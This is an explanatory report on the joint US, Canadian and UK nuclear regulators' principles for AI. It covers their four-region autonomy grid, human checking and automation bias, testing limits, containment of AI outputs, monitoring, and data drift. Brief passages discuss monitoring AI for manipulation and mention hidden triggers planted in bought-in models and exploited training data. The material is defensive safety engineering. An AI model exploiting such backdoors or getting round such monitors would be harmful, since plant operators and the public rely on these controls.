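# The US, Canadian and UK nuclear regulators' joint principles on artificial intelligence

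## What the three regulators published and what force it has

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* on 5 September 2024. It contains high-level principles for using artificial intelligence (AI) at nuclear facilities and in other work with nuclear material. The regulators wrote it for AI developers, end users, licence applicants, licensees and other regulators. The trilateral paper does not bind any of these readers. Its practical effect depends on the laws that already bind nuclear operators, and those laws differ between the three countries.

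### The regulators and their rules

All three agencies regulate through licences. A company that wants to run a reactor must first satisfy the regulator that it can do so safely, and the regulator keeps inspecting it after that. The licensee is the organisation with legal responsibility for a nuclear site or activity. UK documents often use "dutyholder", a slightly broader term that also covers contractors working on the site.

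The NRC licenses and regulates US power reactors from design through to decommissioning. *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (National Academies, 2023) gives its test as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". CNSC staff told an NRC workshop that the CNSC's remit includes power generation, uranium fuel processing and radioactive waste. *U.S., U.K., Canada collaborate on advanced reactor licensing* (Nuclear News, 2024) describes the CNSC's approach as long-established and risk-informed, meaning that scrutiny rises with the likelihood and consequences of failure. The CNSC also offers reactor vendors an optional design review before they apply for a licence.

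ONR is the youngest of the three. The Energy Act 2013 created it, and it became the regulator for nuclear sites in Great Britain in 2014. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes a system in which ONR grants a non-transferable licence to a named company for a defined site, normally with 36 standard conditions. The conditions give ONR continuing powers over the site, such as putting a hold point on an activity so that the licensee needs ONR's consent to go further.

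Most of the 36 conditions are goal-setting, meaning that ONR sets what the licensee must achieve and the licensee decides how. A prescriptive rule would specify which equipment to fit or which procedure to follow. The general goal is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of each further precaution against the risk it would remove.

A British licensee has no complete checklist to work through, so it has to argue that its plant is safe in a document called the safety case. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. The licensee sets out its claims about why the plant is safe, analyses the faults that could occur, and derives the operating limits that follow. Licence condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for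 any operation that may affect safety. The licensee owns the safety case and is its main user. ONR (2025) complained to a government task force that people still misunderstand this and think a safety case exists to satisfy the regulator.

US nuclear regulation has traditionally been more prescriptive than the UK's, but this contrast is becoming less accurate as the NRC moves away from prescription. The NRC's glossary entry *Performance-based regulation* describes the alternative as a focus on measurable results, without specific direction on how to reach them. Part 53 of the federal regulations now contains a licensing framework on these lines, which the NRC proposed and which is open to any reactor technology. The older rules are changing too. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing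 and oversight, which would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants.

How much this difference matters for AI is debatable. ONR told the task force that its own framework can accommodate AI without new legislation, whereas prescriptive regimes have to change their laws or rules for each new technology. ONR was defending its own system, and the American experience only partly supports the claim. From June 2023, NRC staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. The NRC reported in October 2024 that they generally could, though clarification or extra guidance might help in some places.

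A set of principles is likely to be most useful to a company working under goal-setting rules. Such a company is free to propose a neural network, but it must choose its own evidence to persuade the regulator, whereas a company under prescriptive rules knows what it must do to comply.

### How the paper came about

The three agencies set up an informal link in March 2022 to share what they knew about "disruptive, innovative and emerging technologies", a CNSC category that also includes drones, 3D printing and digital twins (computer replicas of physical equipment). According to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*, these exchanges made it clear that all three were interested in AI and that a collective approach made sense.

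The three regulators formed a working group in November 2022. *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Churchill, 2024), a CNSC slide presentation, lists one member from each agency: Kevin Lee, a senior policy officer at the CNSC; Andrew White, an ONR inspector who specialises in electrical and control equipment; and Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC. These three and Daniel Finnigan of ONR were the principal authors. Each agency had its own work on AI to draw on. ONR published research on regulating AI in June 2021, the CNSC published a study of nuclear applications in April 2023, and the NRC had an AI strategic plan for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027.

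An official from each agency signed the text in August 2024, and the Word copy on ONR's website includes all three signature blocks. John R. Tappert, acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, signed on 15 August; Keith Dewar, the CNSC's director of innovation and research, on 16 August; and Shane Turner, ONR's technical director, on 27 August. None of them headed an agency, and two ran research offices, which fits a document that contains no rules.

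ONR's release-day announcement, *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector*, presented the joint work as the first time that international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector. The claim is narrow, because the drug and device regulators of the same three countries had already jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medicine. The trilateral paper lists those principles in its further reading.

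### What counts as AI, and what counts as autonomy

CNSC, ONR and NRC define AI as a family of technologies that "can learn from data or experiences" and can therefore do work that used to depend on human intelligence. An AI system is any system with AI components, such as neural networks. Developers train it on one set of data and test it on an independent set. The model may then stay fixed or keep changing as new data arrive.

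On this definition the distinguishing mark is learning. A long program of hand-written rules appears to fall outside it, however sophisticated its output, while a small statistical model trained on pump vibrations falls inside. That is a sensible place to draw the line for nuclear purposes, since engineers already have standards for conventional software and can trace what each rule does. (Readers who look for the paper on the NRC's website will find AI called "super intelligence" there, because of a White House order of 29 September 2026 on federal agencies' vocabulary. The order left legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name*.)

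In a footnote, the regulators distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation means performing a specific task by rules fixed in advance. Their example is the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator when a measured quantity passes a preset limit. Autonomy means the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before the system went into service. The regulators add that an autonomous system based on AI has some degree of self-direction and can compensate for failures without outside help.

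A system can act without a human and still not be autonomous in this sense. A protection system acts faster than any operator could, but it is only automatic, because its designers decided beforehand what it would do at each limit. AI systems are not always autonomous either. A model that uses maintenance records to suggest which valve to inspect next is AI because it has learned from data, but an engineer decides whether to act on the suggestion. The regulators also accept that a system might be autonomous without using AI.

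The distinction between automatic and autonomous systems matters because the nuclear industry has decades of experience in showing that automatic systems are safe. An engineer can list the conditions under which a protection system should act and test each one. No such list can be complete for a system meant to handle the unforeseen. The amount of autonomy is therefore one of the two axes of the paper's four-region model for sorting AI uses. The other is the significance of failure.

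### What the paper covers

The principles fall into five areas, in no order of importance:

- **Existing safety and security engineering principles:** how far the industry's established methods carry over to AI, and where they leave gaps.
- **Human and organisational factors:** the division of work between people and machines, including trust, training and the handover of control.
- **AI architecture:** how an AI component connects to the systems around it, and how those systems can contain it.
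- **Lifecycle management:** data, retraining and monitoring, from first design to daily use.
- **Documenting AI safety and security:** how to make the case that a system is safe enough when nobody can calculate how likely its AI component is to fail.

The regulators address security throughout the paper and discuss attacks on AI systems at some length. An attacker might exploit the data on which a model was trained, for instance, and many AI systems contain software or data from open sources that the licensee did not produce. In another footnote, however, the regulators put the risk to nuclear facilities from "AI cyber intrusion techniques" out of scope. The paper therefore covers AI that a licensee installs and has to protect, but not AI that an intruder might use against a plant, including a plant with no AI of its own.

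### Legal force

According to the disclaimer at the front, the document is neither a set of requirements nor guidance from any of the three agencies. If guidance or rules on AI prove necessary, each agency will produce them through its usual process. The regulators do not warrant the contents or endorse any standard or product they mention.

The statement that the paper is not guidance makes some difference, at least in Britain. When ONR decides whether a licensee has reduced risk far enough, it considers the law, approved codes of practice, its own guidance and other guidance that it regards as relevant good practice. Guidance can therefore influence a regulatory decision without being law, but the trilateral paper does not have even that status. Readers can easily forget this because the paper uses "should" throughout, as in the advice that a training programme should accompany every new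 system.

If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others "will not necessarily accept deployment of a similar use", and each may carry out its own assessment. For example, a vendor whose weld-inspection model had been accepted at a Canadian plant could not present that decision to ONR as an approval. The regulators do undertake to harmonise their approaches "to the extent practicable", and the vendor's Canadian evidence might still save it work. British regulators already make some use of foreign assessments of reactor designs, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that they published a joint policy on doing so in May 2026.

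A developer who ignores the trilateral paper breaks no rule by doing so, because the binding duties come from elsewhere. For example, a British licensee who let an AI system affect safety without an adequate safety case would breach condition 23, and would have done so before the paper existed. Through the ordinary channel that the disclaimer describes, ONR has also issued guidance on a narrow point, the use of AI to produce safety documents rather than its use in the plant. ONR's inspectors' guide now states that a safety case should be open about where and how AI helped to produce it, for example in drafting text or in safety analysis, and that the dutyholder should check that the material is fit for its purpose.

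The trilateral paper gives developers advance notice of regulators' expectations. Turner said it would help the nuclear community "understand what is important when considering the application of AI". A software firm new to the industry can learn from it that a regulator would reasonably expect a plant operator to identify the existing standards that apply to an AI tool and then look for the gaps they leave. The firm can start with the annex, which groups standards and guidance by topic, from software safety to control rooms. It can also use the paper to prepare for early talks with regulators. ONR, for instance, offers companies that plan to deploy new nuclear technology up to ten technical workshops before they apply for a licence, and the five areas would make a reasonable agenda for the AI parts of a design.

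The paper, however, sets no numerical threshold for acceptable performance and no test for AI systems to meet. A developer who followed every principle would still need a licensee willing to defend the system, and that licensee would have to convince its own regulator.

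## Sorting AI uses by consequence, autonomy and human checking

CNSC, ONR and NRC offer licensees the four-region model for judging how much scrutiny an AI tool deserves, since their trilateral paper sets no pass mark. The model is a grid that plots how badly a fault in the AI could affect safety or security against how much autonomy the AI has.

### The four regions

| Effect of an AI failure on safety or security | A person decides, with help from AI | The machine acts, under supervision or alone |
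|---|---|---|
| Minimal or none | Region one | Region two |
| Could be significant | Region three | Region four |

The horizontal axis runs from more human involvement to less, which is not quite autonomy as the regulators define it in their footnote. They use the word for the ability to handle the unforeseen. An AI controller that adjusts one valve within fixed limits has little of that ability, but it still belongs on the right of the grid because nobody approves each adjustment. The grid is easier to use if one reads the axis as showing whether a person or the AI acts.

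Licensees may have the most freedom in region one. In region two, people have less time to step in when the AI goes wrong, so the licensee must maintain the model and follow a change-control process agreed in advance. Scrutiny rises again in the two regions of the lower row, which differ in whether a person can check the output before anyone acts on it.

For region three, CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of systems that help engineers design or maintain safety equipment. For region four, they suggest AI-optimised control and protection algorithms. A person might in principle be able to check such an algorithm's output, but not within a reasonable time. Similar software could therefore fall in either region. An AI system that proposed new shutdown limits, which engineers then spent a month reviewing, would be in region three, but it would be in region four if it changed the limits itself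 while the reactor was running.

Safety in region four depends on the AI working properly, or on sturdier equipment that limits the harm when it does not. In region three, where safety depends on human checking, the regulators call for a robust verification process because an unnoticed error could still significantly affect safety.

They also warn about common-cause failure. If several reactor sites install the same AI system, one flaw can affect all of them, as can already happen with conventional safety systems. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains why this is hard to avoid. Developers could vary the training data slightly between copies, but nobody can predict what difference that would make, and each version would need its own tests. Small variations would also not fix an overlooked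 requirement or training data that were wrong from the start.

### How a low-consequence tool can add risk

The regulators use the example of a maintenance tool to show that AI uses in the upper row of the grid also need care. A nuclear operator installs an AI system on the turbine plant, which turns the reactor's steam into electricity, to analyse maintenance data and find jobs that staff could do less often. Since the turbine does not protect the reactor, a bad recommendation looks like a commercial problem, leading to some lost output and a repair.

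When staff do less maintenance, worn parts and faulty sensors stay in service longer. This makes spurious turbine trips, in which the turbine shuts down without a real need, more likely. When the turbine stops, the reactor loses its usual outlet for heat and also trips. Each reactor trip is a demand on the reactor protection system, so the system has to act more often. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe avoiding undue stress on that system as a key safety principle.

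Suppose, for illustration, that the protection system fails on one demand in 100,000, and that reactor trips rise from one a year to three. The expected frequency of a failed shutdown is the number of demands a year multiplied by the chance of failure on each, so it triples from one in 100,000 years to three in 100,000 years, even though the protection system is no less reliable.

The "low consequence" label is misleading here because it describes only the equipment that the AI deals with directly. An analyst who asks what happens if the tool is wrong about the turbine will probably consider only the effects on the turbine. The harm appears later, in another system, and each of the tool's recommendations may look reasonable.

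In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) notes that maintenance in general can leave latent faults in a plant, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. Bye works at the Halden project, an international research programme in Norway on people and technology in nuclear plants. Bye still expects human oversight to be easier for offline work like maintenance than in the control room, because engineers have more time to think through the implications. The turbine example suggests that the extra time helps only if the reviewer knows to look beyond the turbine.

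The regulators want licensees assigning an AI tool to a safety class to consider whether the tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether its output can be verified another way. These questions suit software tools better than the turbine case, where the AI can affect safety just by changing how often people look for faults, even if it doesn't create or miss any particular fault.

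### What the human checker is up against

Region three is safer than region four only if the person who checks the output can find the errors. The regulators' section on human and organisational factors is mostly about what could prevent the checker from finding them.

The first decision is which functions go to the AI and which to people. CNSC, ONR and NRC advise developers to describe this split, the new roles it creates, and whether people can intervene. When a machine takes over a function, a person has to supervise it. Supervising AI is harder than supervising other machines because nobody yet has a reliable way to identify its limitations or faults. It may also be unclear whether the supervisor is responsible for what the machine does, which could affect how regulators license reactor operators. Adelard warn that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone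 who takes the blame for errors that the AI gave them little chance of spotting.

Reactor operators are used to equipment they can understand. They can memorise the logic circuits behind a control panel and test a doubtful reading against another instrument. They learn to trust the panel because it is predictable and its faults are usually easy to see. Many AI systems are black boxes that give the user little information about how they got from input to output, so the operator's usual way of checking does not work.

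The regulators expect that operators may distrust the AI and second-guess everything it does, or may assume that it is always right and stop checking. They call the second mistake complacency, and a complacent operator is no longer an effective backup. Adelard describe how both habits can form. People learn to ignore an AI sensor that produces many false alarms, even when an alarm is real. When a system does well on easy cases, people come to trust it on hard ones, where it may not deserve that trust. Bye calls this miscalibrated trust, and points out that a user may distrust a system that is always correct.

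### How well people check AI advice

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, reviews the evidence from medicine, aviation and missile defence. Stein accepts that there is little direct evidence from nuclear work, because few organisations have used such tools there on a large scale.

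The most precise figures come from medicine. In a randomised trial with clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, roughly three times as much. When the biased AI explained its output, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice without explanations. This casts doubt on the idea of solving the black-box problem by having the AI give its reasons.

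People are also poor judges of how they will behave. Stein describes flight-simulator studies in which pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator.

A newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), bears on whether training helps. It gave members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point advice from an AI decision-support system that was sometimes wrong. Among the public, 9.0% made an error of commission by following incorrect advice (143 cases), compared with 3.9% of the cadets (20 cases). However, the cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice, so they were no less prone to distrust the system when it was right. The experiment compared two existing groups, and the cadets may have differed from the public before they had any training. It also did not test errors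 of omission, which are more worrying when an engineer relies on AI to find faults in a design.

Neither the clinicians nor the cadets were running an industrial plant. Moving the experiment into a control room only partly solves this problem, because the participants may still not be operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a realistic simulation of a formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, and one group had an AI decision-support system. Most participants came from a pool of chemical engineering students, and the average age was 25. Licensed reactor operators have far more practice with their own plant and more reason to be careful.

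*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and gave them work in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Some of the bias in the literature may therefore come from participants who had no incentive to check. Stein agrees that experts are less vulnerable than novices but cites systematic reviews that still find both kinds of error among them. It is reasonable to expect reactor staff to do better than the public, but not to assume that they are immune.

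Having more time in region three removes some of the pressure that makes people defer to a machine, but Stein argues that slow work has its own dangers. Over months or years, reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right and stop looking at the underlying evidence. A tool that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Adding reviewers may not help much, because in experiments, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Stein is writing about safety analysts and regulators' own reviews, but an engineering office that checks AI-assisted designs for safety equipment works in much the same way.

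### Keeping people able to intervene

Where the AI controls equipment, someone may have to take over from it. CNSC, ONR and NRC ask how the person or the AI will recognise that this is necessary, how the handover will work, and when and how control can return to the AI. They want displays that support the transfer in normal and failure conditions, and they suggest that new indicators of uncertainty and alarms for doubtful performance may be needed. Adelard compares the operator to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who must both notice that the car is driving unsafely and have time to stop it to provide any protection.

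Handover may become harder in new reactors. In the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC human-factors specialists describe operators who supervise the plant instead of controlling it manually and have few physical cues to warn them of trouble. These operators depend entirely on how clearly their displays show the plant's state.

The regulators expect a training programme for every new system. For AI, this may have to cover how to recognise a failure, take control and put the AI back into service, and it should change as the AI changes. According to Stein, aviation training works better when it exposes people to deliberate failures of the automation than when it only warns them that failures happen. Bye suggests mixing good and bad AI advice at random so that operators have to stay alert, but admits the idea may be too wild. It would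 be hard to defend in a working control room, though it might suit a training simulator.

Telling people where an AI system is weak also seems to help. In two experiments by Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), reported in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, telling some participants about a specific weakness of the AI supporting them improved performance. This information differs from the explanations in the medical trial, which accompanied the AI's advice on individual cases. An operator who knows that a model had little training data from low-power operation, for instance, knows to be suspicious of it at low power.

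Safety and cost are most likely to conflict over staff qualifications. CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend considering a minimum qualification for jobs that AI supports, along with enough trained people to provide backup. Adelard go further and argue that operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. They also observe that a company may be buying AI so that it can use less skilled, cheaper staff. Even if a company keeps its experts, their skills may fade. Bye asks whether a generation that has only monitored machines will be able to intervene.

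The regulators' advice on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that make an organisation put safety first, is less convincing. They write that during development it "should be possible to verify" that safety is the top priority in decision-making algorithms. An engineer can verify this by reading hand-written rules, but it is much less clear that anyone can do so for a neural network, and the regulators accept elsewhere that nobody can currently trace how an AI system's output relates to its input. They are more convincing when they ask how the licensee will monitor the AI's decisions once it is in use. If the monitoring reveals a problem, the licensee could adjust the model or give the task back to a person.

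### Adelard's risk tables

The four-region model takes account of whether a person has time to check an output, but it has no place for whether the person could recognise an error. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, extends the model in this direction. It covers AI in control and instrumentation systems, the equipment that measures and controls what the plant is doing. Adelard first replace the two columns of the grid with four levels of autonomy:

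| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information that operators interpret | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that an operator must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a narrow scope, with an operator able to veto them | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex actions across several systems, with little oversight | High |

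A second table combines the effect of a failure with whether anyone would detect it:

| Can people or monitoring equipment detect the failure? | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, easily | Low | Low | Medium |
| No, or only with in-depth analysis | Low | Medium | High |

The lower row includes outputs that are plausible but wrong. People usually find an error through some symptom, such as a value outside the normal range or a conflict with another instrument, and a plausible error has none. Suppose an AI system recommends inspecting a safety pump every 18 months when the evidence supports every 12. Both intervals look ordinary, so even a careful reviewer has no reason to object. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to repeat the analysis from the original data, which is the work the AI was meant to save. Extra review time does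 not help without an independent way of getting the answer. The same error could also get past reviewers at every site that uses the same model, so separate checks at each site protect less against common-cause failure than they appear to.

Adelard conclude that nobody can assume an operator will intervene in such cases. The failure may go unnoticed until it affects other parts of the plant. This conclusion is the most useful addition to the trilateral paper's scheme because it identifies region-three uses in which the human check is largely nominal.

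The two tables can give the same system different ratings. An AI tool that advises operators on a critical decision rates low for autonomy, but it rates high in the second table if its errors are serious and hard to detect. Adelard acknowledge that an advisory system could pose a high risk if it misled operators, but they give no rule for combining the ratings, so a cautious licensee would use the higher one.

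The tables do not solve the turbine problem either. The second table gives a low rating to a maintenance tool with no direct impact on safety functions, even if nobody can detect its failures. Adelard warn that a non-safety AI system that often fails may put stress on other plant systems or on operators. They still list predictive maintenance among the applications that could pose minimal safety risk, provided that the licensee makes a solid case that the AI's failures will not interfere with safe operation, including by putting undue stress on safety systems. The licensee therefore has to justify the low rating, and the turbine example shows how much work that could take.

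Neither scheme measures absolute risk. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that their grid does not cover how to quantify risk, and Adelard say the same of their autonomy ratings. Bye notes that the NRC defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The grid and the tables help with the first and third. Adelard leave out the frequency of failure because it is hard to determine for AI and may change when developers retrain the model. A "low" rating therefore means only that the risk is lower than in the other cells, and a licensee cannot tell from it whether the risk is low enough to accept.

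## Limiting AI failures and showing that a system is safe

Risk ratings do not measure how often an AI component will fail. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that nobody yet has a way to calculate this, so it is hard to rely on the component for a safety function. They propose getting most of the safety from conventional equipment around the AI. This works only if that equipment can block the AI's dangerous outputs or make them harmless.

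### Why testing is not enough

Engineers often set a reliability target for safety equipment, such as no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. They can use standard statistics to calculate how many tests are needed to support such a target, although the trilateral paper does not include the calculation. If a component fails on each demand with probability p, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a component failing at the target rate has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

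| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| No more than one failure in 10 | 29 |
| No more than one failure in 100 | 299 |
| No more than one failure in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| No more than one failure in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one test fails, the last figure rises to about 47,000. For comparison, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes an AI tool for inspecting welds with a target of 90% detection at 95% confidence, the current industry standard. Finding 29 out of 29 defects would support that target but would be almost no evidence for a claim of one failure in 10,000.

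A computer can run 30,000 tests quickly, but it is harder to make the tests independent of each other and representative of what the component will meet in service. For example, 30,000 video frames from one camera on one afternoon amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. Adelard adds that a person usually has to label each test case or judge each answer, because the AI is doing work that used to need a human.

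Engineers can test conventional software mainly at boundary values, such as the temperature at which an alarm should sound, and expect predictable behaviour in between. AI models can have defects far from any boundary, so passing two similar tests is weak evidence about the cases between them. Developers also tend to split one dataset into training and test data. If that dataset contains no readings from a failed sensor, the tests cannot show how the model would handle one.

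Test results apply only to the version of the model tested. According to Adelard, even a change in the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, so the count of successful tests restarts from zero after retraining. Test results can also stop being valid evidence without retraining, if conditions at the plant change and the tests no longer represent them.

### Simple technology and existing standards

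The regulators' engineering advice starts with using the simplest technology that suits the job. Engineers can analyse how a simple device fails, and it is less likely to fail in an unforeseen way. Sometimes this means leaving AI out because it would complicate a straightforward system. In other cases, it means pairing AI with a simple device that stops the AI's failures from causing harm.

A licensee that still wants to use AI should start from existing standards. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No standard covers such a system, but standards exist for control rooms, safety software and classifying equipment by its importance to safety. The licensee would work through these and list where they do not fit the AI.

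Traceability is one likely gap, because engineers normally trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, and a neural network has no such part. The licensee could address this with AI-based techniques that give some confidence about how the system might fail, or with conventional equipment to which the existing standards fully apply. Conventional equipment should be easier to justify, since the licensee can use established evidence for it. The regulators do not expect standards specific to nuclear AI to be ready soon.

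The consequences of failure may be so serious in some uses that a licensee would find AI very hard to justify, while in others the benefits may outweigh the risk. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. If AI took over the handling, workers would receive a lower radiation dose, and the risk of the AI damaging the cabinet might be negligible in comparison.

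The comparison is difficult because the licensee cannot calculate the risk without knowing how often the AI will fail. The argument is much stronger if the equipment limits the damage a failure can do, for instance because the robot arm is too weak to break the cabinet. The regulators also advise designers to plan for recovery from failures. Adelard explains that if recovery is far more hazardous than the original task, the AI would need a level of reliability that nobody could realistically justify. For example, a robot that saves workers a small radiation dose every day might not be worthwhile if someone had to open a contaminated cabinet whenever it jammed.

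### Containing the AI

Containing an AI's failures starts with a clear system boundary, which defines the data the AI receives, the commands it can send and what happens when something goes wrong. Conventional equipment can then limit the AI's output. Suppose an AI system adjusts the speed of a pump, and a simple controller rejects any speed outside 40% to 60% of the maximum. If every speed in that range is safe, the pump's speed stays safe however often the AI is wrong, so the AI's unknown failure probability doesn't affect the risk of an unsafe pump speed.

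Adelard points out that the same would be true if a random number generator chose the speed. Safe limits therefore do not justify using AI. The licensee must also show that the AI does the job well enough to be preferable to a conventional controller.

Isolation keeps a failure in the AI from reaching other systems. It supports defence in depth, in which several independent layers protect the plant. Suppose an AI leak detector misses one leak in ten, and a conventional detector misses one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one leak in 10,000. Showing that the AI meets its one-in-ten rate takes about 29 successful tests, instead of the 30,000 it would need to meet the one-in-10,000 rate alone, and established methods can support the conventional detector's rate.

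Independence is hard to achieve, however. If both detectors use the same sensor, one fault can disable both. Even with separate sensors, a leak that is hard for the AI to detect may also be hard for the other detector.

CNSC, ONR and NRC want licensees to monitor both the AI and the physical plant, including for signs that someone is trying to manipulate the AI. Adelard explain what a monitor can check and where it may fall short:

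- **Inputs:** A monitor can check that the AI is working in the conditions it was developed for. This is easy for a temperature but hard for the lighting in a photograph. Software that detects unfamiliar data generally depends on the training data too, so Adelard advise against relying on it heavily.
- **Internal state:** Many models produce a confidence score with each answer. Adelard warn against treating the score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.
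- **Outputs:** A monitor can compare the AI's commands with limits that engineers have shown to be safe.

Detecting a problem is useful only if the system can then reach a safe state or hand over to something else. Conventional equipment often cannot do the AI's job, so the system will probably have to hand over to a person, which brings the difficulties of human checking.

The regulators also favour modular design, which divides an AI system into smaller parts with clearly defined functions. This makes faults easier to trace than in a single large model. But modularity alone does not stop a fault in one part from affecting others. If an image-recognition module mistakes steam for smoke, the next module may act on that error even when it is working as designed.

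### When output limits fail

An output limit is enough only if every value it allows is safe in every condition. Suppose the AI controls coolant flow. A fixed range may not be safe, because a flow that is adequate at low power could be dangerously low at full power. Engineers could make the limit depend on reactor power, then temperature and pressure, but each addition makes the limiter more complicated. If the limiter eventually had to calculate the right flow itself, the plant would not need the AI.

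Limits do not help when the AI has only two possible outputs and either can be wrong. For example, an AI system that decides whether to shut down a reactor could cause an unnecessary outage or fail to act in an emergency. Adelard suggests backing up an AI shutdown function with a conventional system or an operator. Highly autonomous systems pose an even harder problem, because a series of individually harmless actions can be dangerous in combination. A monitor may be able to react only after the system has become unsafe.

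Adelard suggest using a simpler AI model that can veto the main AI's output where conventional equipment cannot judge it. For instance, a decision tree, whose steps a person can follow, could check a neural network's decisions. They propose this for cases where the consequences of failure are tolerable, such as when the plant has a safe state to fall back on. The checking model still needs its own evidence.

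AI is easier to contain when engineers can verify its output before using it. For example, an AI system could propose hundreds of component designs, which conventional software would then analyse. Adelard note that even a very high failure rate may be acceptable here, because the engineers need only one good design and can reject the others.

### Data, drift and retraining

Even a contained AI needs a good model, and a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data. CNSC, ONR and NRC want developers to specify the data they need, check its quality and control it throughout the system's life. Adelard break this down into three tests: the data must be relevant to the intended use, trustworthy, and sufficient to cover the conditions the AI will face.

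Nuclear plants often lack the most important data, because accidents and serious defects are rare. ONR mentions weld inspection, where developers have few examples of bad welds because manufacturing quality is high. They can add simulated defects or data from other industries, but then they must show that these resemble the defects found in nuclear welds. Developers may also over-represent rare events in the data so that the model learns to recognise them. This could make the model better at finding leaks, for example, but the data would no longer reflect how often leaks occur.

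Biased data can produce a model that appears to work, but for the wrong reason. Adelard give the example of a medical model that learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-rays because most of the positive cases came from there. It could do well in tests on images from the same hospitals and then fail elsewhere. Models bought from other companies add a security problem, since the buyer often cannot find out where the code and training data came from, and someone may have built in a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

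An AI system's performance can decline after installation through data drift or model drift. In data drift, the original data no longer represent what the system receives, perhaps because a sensor has aged. In model drift, the model no longer represents the process. For example, after engineers replace a pump, the same vibration may indicate a different kind of wear. The regulators suggest automatic monitoring for both, but a monitor may only show that something has changed, so engineers still have to identify the change.

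Retraining can restore performance, but it can also introduce new bias or make the model fit its training data too closely. Because it can change the model's behaviour on any input, unlike fixing a bug in one part of a conventional program, Adelard expect any change to the training data or process to require complete revalidation of the model. ONR are more flexible about changes in general and suggest an impact assessment to decide how much to repeat. The two positions are compatible if the assessment distinguishes a change to the model from, say, a change to the screen that displays its results.

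A system that keeps learning while in use is the hardest case, because the evidence that it is safe can go out of date at any time. Adelard would limit such systems to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might do.

Moving a model to a new setting raises similar problems even if the model stays the same. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role. A licensee might want to use it in a room that contains safety equipment. The new room could have different lighting, equipment and sources of smoke, and a missed fire would matter more. The licensee would therefore have to reassess the system's performance and the standard it must meet. ONR agree that a transferred system needs revalidation, but think general lessons from the first use could speed up the second.

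### What the safety documentation must show

CNSC, ONR and NRC expect AI documentation to include familiar items such as test procedures, verification manuals and user guides. It should also explain how the AI could fail, how a failure could spread, how uncertain the AI's performance is and why its data are adequate. The licensee must show that the plant can tolerate a failure or that another, sufficiently reliable system will deal with it.

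The regulators want licensees to understand how an AI system may fail, but they also say that it can fail in unexpected ways and that the causes will be hard to determine. A practical response is to start with the system's possible outputs. Engineers may not know why a model would set the wrong pump speed, but they can list the speeds it is able to set and analyse what each would do to the plant.

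Adelard identify three claims that a licensee could make about a possible failure:

- The rest of the system can tolerate it.
- Other equipment or people will prevent it from causing harm.
- The AI removes or reduces greater risks than it creates.

Each claim needs different evidence. To show that the system can tolerate a failure, the licensee must know the AI's full range of outputs. To show that something else will prevent harm, it needs evidence about the monitor or the person, including how quickly they can act. For the claim about greater risks, as in the glove-box example, it must compare the risks of doing the job with and without AI.

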